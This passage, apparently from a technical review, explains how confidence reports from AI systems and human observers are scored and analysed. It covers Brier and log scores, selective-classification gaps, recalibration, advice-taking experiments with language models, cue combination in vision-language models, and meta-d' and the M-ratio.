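Whether an observer is overconfident therefore also depends on the purpose of the report. At d' = 2, an observer with a threshold of 0.60 is slightly underconfident for the reward scheme above but overconfident for the 80% target. Many experiments let participants decide what "high" means, which leaves no clear standard for calling them overconfident.

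These formulas assume that confidence is based on the same evidence as the answer. Maniscalco and colleagues also simulated observers whose confidence relied on a degraded copy of x. With d' = 2 and Q = 3, adding noise to the copy moved the best threshold towards the midpoint. Evidence that looks weak after the noise may have been stronger when the observer answered, so the answer is more likely to be correct than it seems. When the goal was hit rate minus false-alarm rate, the same noise moved the best threshold away from the midpoint, but shrinking the evidence moved it towards the midpoint. How such an observer should adjust its threshold therefore depends on both its goal and what is wrong with its evidence.

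### Reporting a probability

An observer that doesn't know how people will use its reports can give the probability itself and let each user choose a threshold. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the probability one believes always gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability p of being right and the observer reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

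which is lowest when f equals p. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and a report of 100% has 0.30. The absolute difference between report and outcome looks like a natural alternative, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for 100%, so it rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened, is also proper, but it punishes extreme errors much more. A wrong answer costs ten times as much at 99.9% confidence as at 50%, against four times under the Brier score. The two rules agree on the best report but can disagree about which of two imperfect observers is better. (The logarithmic score also underlies metacognitive information, a measure that a later section covers.)

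Suppose a user accepts an answer when the reported confidence f exceeds a threshold t. Accepting a wrong answer loses the user t, and rejecting a right one loses 1 − t. If the reports are honest, t is the best threshold for this user. Averaging the loss over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives ½(1 − f)² for a right answer and ½f² for a wrong one, which is half the Brier score. A good Brier score therefore means the reports work well on average across all thresholds. For a user with one known threshold, a plain "high" or "low" could be just as useful.

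Any excess over the optimal observer's Brier score has two parts. Write p for the posterior confidence, f for the report and a_f for the share of correct answers among those with report f. As long as the report uses nothing beyond the evidence behind p,

Brier score = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(f − a_f)²] + E[(p − a_f)²]

where E is the average over all answers. The first term is the optimal observer's own score. The second is miscalibration. The third is the grouping loss, the information that the reports leave out. Three observers with d' = 2 show the difference.

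| Reports | Optimal observer's score | Miscalibration | Lost information | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior confidence | 0.1124 | 0 | 0 | 0.1124 |
| Always 84.1% | 0.1124 | 0 | 0.0211 | 0.1335 |
| Posterior confidence if d' were 4 | 0.1124 | 0.0082 | 0 | 0.1206 |

The observer that always reports 84.1% is as well calibrated as the optimal one but has the worst score. The observer that believes its d' is 4 is overconfident by about 7.5 percentage points on average, but relabelling its reports would bring its score down to the optimum.

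Murphy's decomposition needs only reports and outcomes, so researchers can apply it to any system. But it cannot show how much information the reports lost, because that requires p.

### Deciding which questions to answer

Machine-learning researchers call a system that can decline to answer a selective classifier. A later section describes an experiment in which Qwen models do this. The system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. If a radiologist has time to check 20% of the scans, the system has to handle the rest, so its coverage is 80%. Only the order of the confidence reports affects which scans go to the radiologist. Squaring every report would ruin the calibration but send the same scans to the radiologist. But a user who accepts answers above 80% confidence needs calibrated reports.

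An accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy of the accepted answers at each level of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot compare it with the curve of the perfect-ordering oracle, which accepts all the right answers before any wrong one. If the system's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is no greater than a, and a/c beyond that. The selective-classification gap is the difference:

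gap(c) = oracle's accuracy at c − system's accuracy at c

System A, with its three confidence levels, has three natural points on the curve.

| Coverage | System A | Optimal observer at d' = 2 | Perfect-ordering oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 77.5% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 100% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

At 77.5% coverage, System A falls 9.7 points short of the oracle and the optimal observer falls 9.2 points short, so better use of the evidence could recover only 0.5 points.

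The area between the two curves summarises the gap in one number. For a system that accepts answers at random, the area is −a ln(a), where a is accuracy, which gives 0.145 at 84% accuracy. For an optimal observer at d' = 2, it is about 0.04. The optimal observer's area depends heavily on task difficulty, and is about 0.15 at d' = 1 and 0.008 at d' = 3. A smaller gap can therefore come from an easier task or a more accurate system, without better self-assessment.

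### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot consider the case of two labels, 0 and 1, and prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. η is the probability that the true label is 1 given the input, and η_h is the probability that the classifier's answer is right.

| Source | Definition | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over accepted inputs | Repeated or cleaner labels |
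| Approximation error | Average of \|η_h − η\| over accepted inputs | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Average η_h for the best possible selection minus that for the actual one | Confidence scores that reorder the answers |
| Statistical noise | Proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n) for n test answers, where 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds | More data for evaluation |
| Other slack | Imperfect training, and differences between training and test data | Better optimisation, adaptation to new data |

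The approximation term should measure how much worse the classifier's answers are than the best possible ones, but the printed formula doesn't. When the classifier answers 1, η_h equals η and the term is zero, however bad the answer is. When it answers 0, η_h is 1 − η and the term is |1 − 2η|, which is largest when one label is almost certain. If an input's label is 0 with 95% probability, the right answer, 0, adds 0.90 to the approximation error, and the wrong answer, 1, adds nothing. A classifier that always makes the best choice can therefore have a large approximation error where it predicts class 0.

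The bound can fail with this formula. Suppose a classifier always answers 1 and each input has a 40% chance of being labeled 1. At 40% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 100% and the classifier's is 40%, so the gap is 60 points. The Bayes noise is 40 points and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, which leaves the bound 20 points short. Using the average of max(η, 1 − η) − η_h instead adds the missing 20 points, and this average is zero for a classifier that always makes the best choice.

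Even with the correction, the terms are not shares of the gap. Bayes noise and the corrected approximation error add up to the whole error rate among accepted answers, and that alone is at least as large as the gap. An intermediate step in Rabanser and Papernot's proof offers a more useful split, which is exact:

gap = (oracle − best possible selection) + (best possible selection − actual selection)

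Here the "best possible selection" consists of the answers with the highest true probability of being right. For System A at 77.5% coverage, the two parts are 9.2 and 0.5 points if x is all the evidence there is. Only the second part, the ranking error, comes from using the evidence poorly to order the answers.

The mistake in the formula doesn't affect the experiments, which measure the gap directly while varying one suspected cause at a time. On an artificial task with two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew when Rabanser and Papernot added noise and when they used a simpler classifier. It also grew when they distorted or corrupted test images in a way that was absent from the training data.

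The same pattern appeared in two sizes of the language model Gemma 3. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 56.2% to 68.9% and reduced the gap area from 0.114 to 0.091. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5% and the gap area fell from 0.107 to 0.082.

The larger model's higher accuracy can account for all of this improvement. On ARC-Challenge, accepting answers at random would have given areas of 0.324 for the smaller model and 0.257 for the larger, so both were left with about 35% of the random gap. On MMLU the smaller model was left with 35% and the larger with 37%, so by this measure the larger Gemma was no better at ordering its answers on either benchmark.

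Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on them. The smaller Gemma had a gap area of 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest, which is close to 0.37, the most that random acceptance can produce at any accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but people and models can also disagree because a question is hard. A hard question with a definite answer has no Bayes noise, and a better model could close the part of the gap that comes from such questions.

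### Why recalibration barely helps

Engineers often recalibrate a model after training by passing its confidence through a function learned from extra data. A strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order, so the system accepts the same answers at every coverage and the gap cannot change.

The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's answer scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of inputs by confidence when there are two possible answers, but can change it when there are three or more. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the model's confidence is higher for the first input (58% versus 51%), but at T = 3 it is higher for the second (43% versus 41%).

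Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are rare because they require finely tuned scores. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a pair that changes order at one temperature keeps its new order at the temperatures just beyond. The experimental evidence is better. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the same work, reports these results for three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories.

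| Classifier | Measure | Original confidence | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap area | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap area | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap area | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but did not change its gap. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced the gap for every classifier. Averaging reorders the answers because the networks disagree more about some images than others. It also changes the answers themselves, so part of the reduction may come from higher accuracy.

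Some recalibration methods can make the ordering worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every answer in a confidence range the same new value, so the system has to choose among tied answers at random. The thesis recommended a form of binning to reduce the gap, but the later paper with Papernot advises against it.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a classifier's internal activity contained information about its errors that its confidence left out. They trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from the activity in its last hidden layer, and compared the squared error of these predictions with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew considerably during training, even over temperature-scaled confidence, so miscalibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories,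 the advantage stayed near its initial level. The CIFAR-100 result suggests that the classifier fell short of the broader internal-evidence observer, which can use everything in the system's activity, and the gap to the oracle alone could not have shown this shortfall.

### Advising a person

When an AI system gives advice, the person who receives it also has an opinion. The person should follow the AI system only when its answer is more likely to be right than their own, so the best threshold depends on the person as well as the system. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate how often such a pair would be right. Let h be the person's accuracy, θ the AI system's accuracy, and d the distance in standard deviations between the system's confidence in right and wrong answers, measured on a log-odds scale. Then

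combined accuracy = h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The first part of the formula covers cases in which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases in which they rightly follow the system. AUROC2 is Φ(d/√2).

A less accurate system can be the better adviser if its AUROC2 is high enough. For a person who is right 55% of the time, a system with 66% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.76 would raise accuracy to 71%. A system with only 60% accuracy would do as well if its AUROC2 were about 0.85. This advantage disappears when the person has almost nothing to contribute. In Li and Steyvers's example, someone who is right 1% of the time should always follow the system, so only the system's accuracy matters.

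In a test of the prediction, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person answered, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. The last column gives the formula's prediction for someone who starts at 55%, the participants' average.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
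|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better with the assistant that was right 55% of the time than with three of the assistants that were right 66% of the time. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the differences were statistically significant.

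The formula has no term for calibration because Li and Steyvers assume that the person knows how often the system is right at each level of confidence. Participants could learn this over 100 trials, since they saw the correct answer after each one. Calibration also matters for someone who hasn't learned this and takes a new system's "95%" at face value.

The assistants with an AUROC2 of 0.99 were also unusually good at recognising their errors. If there were only two possible answers, a system that knew so reliably when it was wrong could switch to the other one. With four colours, it can know that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right, but few real systems are likely to be this good at recognising their errors while being only 55% accurate. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.84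 between accuracy and AUROC2. For image classifiers, the correlation was 0.90. The more accurate of two real systems will therefore usually also have the more informative confidence, although three versions of Llama, Meta's open model, combined low accuracy with a high AUROC2.

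## Tasks built so that the correct confidence can be computed

For most questions, nobody knows the probabilities that generate the evidence, so the optimal observer's confidence can't be computed exactly. Researchers who build their own task can choose those probabilities and use Bayes' rule to compute the optimal posterior confidence on every trial. The system's error is its reported confidence minus the optimal confidence.

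This makes even a single trial informative. If the correct confidence is 80%, a report of 67% is 13 points too low, whether or not the answer turns out to be right.

### From a known task to an error

A simple example uses two bags of marbles. Two thirds of the marbles in bag A are red and the rest are blue, while bag B has the opposite mix. A coin toss selects a bag, and someone draws four marbles from it, putting each one back before the next draw. The system sees the four colours and reports its confidence that they came from bag A.

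The coin toss makes the prior odds 1 to 1. A red marble is twice as likely to come from bag A as from bag B, so each red marble doubles the odds of bag A. Each blue marble halves them. Three red marbles and one blue give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The researcher tells the system how the task works, asks for its confidence and subtracts the correct figure. Here are the results for an invented system whose log odds are always half what they should be.

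| Marbles drawn | Correct confidence in bag A | System's report | Error (points) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red | 94.1% | 80.0% | −14.1 | 0.081 |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 80.0% | 66.7% | −13.3 | 0.044 |
| 2 red, 2 blue | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 red, 3 blue | 20.0% | 33.3% | +13.3 | 0.044 |
| 4 blue | 5.9% | 20.0% | +14.1 | 0.081 |

The average error, or bias, is zero because the reports are too low when the evidence favours bag A and too high when it favours bag B. If the system reported its confidence in whichever bag it thought more likely, all its errors would be underestimates, averaging 9.5 points.

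A line fitted to the log odds reveals the fault in either case. If p is the correct confidence and f the report,

ln[f/(1 − f)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)]

The intercept a measures a constant lean towards one option, and the slope b measures how strongly the system reacts to evidence. This system has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. A slope above 1 would mean it overreacts.

The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the reported ones:

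p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

This is the average extra penalty the system would incur under the logarithmic score by reporting f instead of p. It is never negative, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. With more than two options, the researcher adds a term for each option.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

A language model that receives advice faces a similar problem. Its confidence before the advice serves as the prior, and the adviser's accuracy gives the likelihood. If the model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability r recommends the other option, then

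confidence after contrary advice = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

With p at 0.7 and r at 0.8, the correct confidence after the adviser disagrees is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. If the adviser agrees, r and 1 − r change places and the result is 0.90. Both pieces of advice are equally strong, since each changes the odds by a factor of 4, but disagreement should lower confidence by 33 points while agreement should raise it by only 20. Reacting more to disagreement than to agreement is therefore not in itself evidence of bias.

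In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used this formula to judge how models react to advice. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The main model they tested, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated the model's confidence from its scores for the two answer letters, after temperature scaling.

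A second prompt repeated the question and added advice from a fictitious adviser model, whose accuracy was stated as between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or gave no visible recommendation. Half of the prompts showed the model being tested its own first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first answer like this would be impossible with people, because they remember what they answered.

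The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal. A positive figure means overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | Shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
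| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

Every model became overconfident when shown its own answer, although the answer added no evidence. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma 3 12B changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden, so the effect seems to depend on the answer being the model's own.

Contrary advice had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 2.58 times the amount the formula gives, while agreeing advice moved it by 1.10 times that amount. The ratios for contrary advice were 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figures are harder to interpret because its confidence was already 15 points too low without advice.

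The figure of +0.7 for Gemma 3 27B probably results from two errors that cancel, rather than from near-perfect judgement. The model gained too much confidence from seeing its answer and lost too much on hearing the advice.

The model's choices also show the overreaction. An optimal observer switches answers when a disagreeing adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so it should ignore an adviser who is right 50% of the time. When such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

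All these gaps measure consistency with the model's own prior, which may be wrong. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on questions that it gets right only half the time. After contrary advice from an adviser with 80% accuracy, the formula gives 37%, but the model's real chance of being right is 20%. A model that correctly reported 20% would appear to overreact. Temperature scaling only reduces this problem. After scaling, the expected calibration error was still 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.14 for GPT-4o.

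The model's confidence can't be judged against real outcomes, because the adviser was fictitious. When the design called for disagreement, the adviser contradicted the model's first answer whether or not that answer was right. Gemma 3 12B's first answer was right about three quarters of the time, so contrary advice was right only about a quarter of the time, regardless of the accuracy the prompt gave for the adviser.

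The formula also assumes that the adviser is right equally often when the model is right and when it is wrong. But the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset, and models trained on the same data may share mistakes. Suppose the 80% adviser is right 90% of the time when the model is right, and 57% of the time when it is wrong. Contrary advice should lower confidence from 70% to 29%, and agreement should raise it only to 83%. Shared mistakes could therefore justify some of the asymmetry, but in this example the correct fall in confidence is only 1.2 times as large as the one the formula gives.

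### Cues whose reliability researchers must measure

An adviser's accuracy can be written into a prompt. The reliability of a blurred image can't, so researchers estimate it from the system's errors when it has only that cue. If two cues have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations σ_text and σ_image, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the text has the weight

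w_text = (1/σ_text²) / (1/σ_text² + 1/σ_image²)

and the image has the rest. If the text alone gives a typical error of 1 cm and the image alone 2 cm, the text should get 80% of the weight, and the typical error of the combination falls to 0.89 cm. An observer who reported a margin of error should narrow it accordingly. Most studies of this kind score the estimate itself, so they reveal only indirectly how far a system trusts each cue.

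In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) applied the method to nine models in their benchmark, BayesBench. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of the lengths of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze, and the duration of a conversation. In the first three tasks, the models received text, an image or both.

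GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined the cues poorly. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.20 with the image, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. If those errors were independent and unbiased, the image should get about 0.25% of the weight. But when GPT-5 Mini had both cues, the image still affected its answers and made them less accurate than the text allowed.

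Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, had a smaller error with both cues than the supposedly optimal combination. That combination is optimal only among weighted averages, and Ma and colleagues found that a more flexible, non-linear model described Maverick's answers better. One version of their reference is also questionable because it measures reliability by how much a model's responses vary, so a model that always gave the same number would count as perfectly reliable.

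The ideal can change even when the data stay the same. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each model received an image of a blurred marker on a ruled line and a sentence that placed the marker within an interval. The researchers varied the blur and the width of the interval, and made the two cues disagree slightly. They compared the weight each model gave the image with the weight it should have given.

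The comparison depends on how the observer interprets the sentence. Suppose the sentence places the marker between 0.4 and 0.6, while the estimate from the image is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.03. An observer who treats the interval as a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 0.5, gives the image 79% of the weight and answers 0.539. An observer who treats every position in the interval as equally likely gives the image 94% of the weight and answers 0.547. The second interpretation fits the sentence better, and using it changed the results considerably. The slopes below relate the models' weights to the ideal weights, so a slope of 1 is best.

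| Model | Slope if the interval is normal | Slope if the interval is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Two models go from almost ideal to clearly short of ideal, even though none of their answers changed. Even the lower slopes may overstate how much the models blend cues. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the interval, so a model that usually copies the text and occasionally reads the ruler could produce an average weight of 0.3 on the image.

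In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured familiar objects in photographs, for example by making a banana purple, to see whether naming the object biased the models towards its usual colour. It did, by 4 to 9 percentage points on clear images. But their calculation of the ideal response failed a calibration check, so they reported the effect without comparing it with the ideal.

A third study predicts how strongly a model should prefer one answer over another. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, assembled 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image support different answers. A passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. They measured each model's log odds between the two answers with the question alone (s_0), with the passage (s_T), with the image (s_V) and with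 both. If the passage and the image are independent evidence, the log odds with both should be

s_T + s_V − s_0

The subtraction is necessary because s_T and s_V each include the prior. If the question alone gives even odds, the passage gives 8 to 1 for grey, and the image gives 4 to 1 for blue, the model should favour grey by 2 to 1.

This rule explained between 48% and 72% of the variance in the preferences of four small models, on combinations of blurred images and garbled passages. A version with a fitted weight for each cue explained 69% to 86%. Both did better than a rule that follows only the more confident cue, so the models seem to combine evidence. The fitted weights were all below 1 (0.43 to 0.86 for text and 0.59 to 0.93 for images), which suggests that the models use each cue less when they have both.

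Part of that shortfall may come from random error in s_T and s_V, which pulls a fitted weight towards zero. Averaging over many questions reduces this error. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages instead of single questions, the text weights for Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from about 0.84 to between 0.97 and 1.07. Those for Qwen3.5-4B rose only to between 0.55 and 0.70, so that model probably does underweight text.

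A model may give images more weight and still follow the text, because the text can provide more evidence. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images, but on clear inputs the passages provided 1.4 to 2.9 times as much evidence as the images, partly because they state the answer outright. As in the advice study, the benchmark comes from the model's own probabilities, so a model that misread every image could still combine its misreadings perfectly.

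### Wrong reports that contain the right information

The invented system in the marble task gave wrong reports, but doubling its log odds would correct all of them. With an exact posterior, researchers can look for such a correction in a real model and check it on cases they did not use to find it.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) calibrates the probabilities that a model assigns to complete phrases. In an illustration, a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so the method adds their probabilities to get 0.60. A function fitted to cases with known posteriors then converts the grouped probabilities into probabilities for the patient's actual state, where urgent might get perhaps 0.51.

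Grouping reduces the effect of wording. If a different prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40, the more probable phrase changes but the total stays at 0.60. The fitted function is still necessary because 0.60 is the probability that the model will give an urgent answer, which may not equal the probability that the patient needs urgent care.

Dixon tested two language models on simulated cases with exact posteriors. After the correction, the phrase probabilities recovered the posteriors of new cases, with margins of error as reliable as intended. The uncorrected probabilities did not have the right spread. On descriptions of financial markets, the corrected probabilities also did better than the confidence figures the same models wrote when asked. The corrected probabilities stayed largely stable when Dixon paraphrased the evidence, but they still depended on its order.

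The correction uses only the phrase probabilities, so any information that distinguishes one case from another must already be in them. A poor raw report is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information for a better one. The result does not show that the model calculates a posterior, because in the marble task, a system that merely became more likely to say "bag A" with each red marble would give someone else enough information to calculate it. Fitting the correction also requires known posteriors, which are available only where someone has built or modelled the task.

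### Ordinary questions have no known posterior

Nobody can write down the likelihoods for a question about who won a prize in 2010, because the evidence is whatever the model retained from its training data, and the reliability of that evidence varies between facts in ways that no experimenter controls. Good performance on artificial tasks also may not carry over to factual questions, since a model could solve the marble task by arithmetic and still be unable to tell which of its memories are accurate.

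With ordinary questions, researchers can usually check only whether confidence moves in the right direction. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) added different kinds of evidence to questions about science, trivia and arithmetic. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models, became more confident with supporting evidence but often broke the other two rules.

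It can be hard to judge even which direction confidence should move. On the science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence from 85% to 71%, which breaks the rule. But the passage also distracted the model, lowering its accuracy from 67% to 53%. An observer assessing the model's answers, rather than the science, should have lowered its confidence by the same 14 points.

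## Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Researchers can work out how informative confidence ratings should be overall, even when nobody can compute the correct confidence for each question. In a two-way choice, they can calculate d' from the answers, and d' determines the best type 2 ROC curve that ratings based on the same evidence could produce. The standard measure of metacognitive efficiency reverses this calculation. Researchers take the curve that the ratings did produce and find the d' that an optimal observer would need to produce it. This value is called meta-d', and the M-ratio is meta-d' divided by the real d'.

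Suppose an unbiased system has a d' of 2. An optimal observer with the same d' would have an AUROC2 of 0.80, but the system's is only 0.66, and its type 2 ROC curve matches that of an optimal observer with a d' of 1. The system's meta-d' is therefore 1, and its M-ratio is 1/2, or 0.5. Its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an optimal observer with a d' of 1.

In 2003, Galvin and colleagues derived the distributions of evidence behind correct and wrong answers from the distributions for the two stimuli. As Fleming and Lau explain, this gives each value of d' its own ideal type 2 ROC curve for a given bias. These curves don't overlap, so an observed curve can be matched to a single d'. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) used this match to define a measure designed to be unaffected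 by response bias and type 1 performance.

### From a table of ratings to meta-d'

Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the full procedure in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. The first step is to count how often each combination of stimulus, answer and rating occurs. Here are System A's 200 answers again, with an invented split between the two kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | Answer | Rated 80% | Rated 90% | Rated 99% |
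|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Positive" | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Negative | "Positive" | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Negative | "Negative" | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Positive | "Negative" | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The answers give a d' of 1.99 and a c of 0. Maniscalco and Lau prefer to leave the ratings out of this step because using them to estimate d' would mix type 1 and type 2 performance.

The researcher then tries out values of meta-d'. For each trial value m, the model has a criterion c_m and, on either side of it, cut-offs that separate the levels of confidence. If k_y and k_(y+1) are the cut-offs that bound rating y, an optimal observer would give that rating to the following share of its correct "S2" answers:

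P(rating y | S2, "S2") = [Φ(k_(y+1) − m/2) − Φ(k_y − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(c_m − m/2)]

Replacing m/2 with −m/2 gives the share for wrong "S2" answers, and similar formulas cover the "S1" answers.

The criterion has to move when m differs from d'. System B's criterion lies 0.49 below the midpoint, about halfway to the mean for negative sentences. If d' were only 1, that mean would lie at −0.5, and an observer with the same criterion would call about half of all negative sentences positive. Maniscalco and Lau therefore hold the ratio c/d' fixed, which puts the criterion at −0.25 when m = 1, again halfway to the mean.

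A computer then searches for the meta-d' and the confidence cut-offs that make the observed ratings most probable. It does so by maximising

log-likelihood = Σ n × ln P

over all the cells of the table, where n is the count in a cell and P is the model's probability for it. For System A, the best fit has a meta-d' of about 1.8, with cut-offs roughly 0.44 and 1.14 from the midpoint, so the M-ratio is about 0.9.

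| | Correct answers rated 99% | Wrong answers rated 99% | Wrong answers rated 90% or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Optimal observer with d' = 1.8 | 50% | 11% | 48% |
| Optimal observer with d' = 1.99 | 50% | 9% | 45% |

System A gives its wrong answers slightly more confidence than an optimal observer with the same d' would. But the table contains only 32 wrong answers, and a 95% confidence interval for the M-ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.3, so System A may well be optimal.

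Sampling error remains visible with more data. In *metasignal*, Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) simulate 800 answers from an observer whose ratings depend only on how far the evidence lies from the midpoint. The observer follows the standard model exactly, so its true M-ratio is 1, but the estimate is 0.955.

*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) presents a Bayesian version of the method, which replaces the single best estimate with a range of plausible values. Its hierarchical form fits a whole group of participants together, so each person's estimate draws on the others' data, which helps when each person has given few ratings. *HMeta-d* also removes the need for "edge correction", the practice of adding small made-up counts to empty cells so that the fit can proceed.

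### What a low M-ratio means

An M-ratio below 1 means that the ratings are less informative than the standard model predicts from the answers, but it does not identify the cause. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory". They simulated an observer with d' = 2 that based its answers on the evidence x and its ratings on x plus extra noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 10 million trials, meta-d' was 1.07, so the M-ratio was just over 0.5, but a different fault could have produced the same value.

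Meta-d' is only approximately the sensitivity an observer would have if it answered from the information behind its confidence ratings. In the simulation, that information is the noisy copy, which has a standard deviation of √2. An observer who answered from it would have a d' of 2/√2, or 1.41, well above the meta-d' of 1.07. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) uses this common approximation when it describes meta-d' as the sensitivity that a "rater" judging an "actor's" answers would have shown if it had answered for itself.

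Whether meta-d' or the M-ratio matters more depends on the question. Two observers might both have a meta-d' of 1, but one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2. Maniscalco and Lau regard the two observers' confidence ratings as equally good in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone who relies on the ratings. But only the observer with a d' of 2 could improve its ratings without better evidence, and the M-ratio shows this.

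An M-ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the best possible ordering of the answers. The procedure fits the ratings for "S1" and "S2" answers separately, so it doesn't account for any mismatch between them. Maniscalco and Lau give the example of an unbiased observer with d' = 2 that reports high confidence when x is below −1 or above 1. It does so for 59% of its correct answers and 14% of its wrong ones. If the cut-offs move to −1.5 and 0.76, it still reports high confidence for 14% of its wrong answers, but for only 54% of its correct ones. Meta-d' is 2 in both cases. A language model that gave high ratings more readily to "positive" than to "negative" could therefore have an M-ratio of 1, yet a user who ranked all its answers together would miss some errors they would have caught with better-matched ratings.

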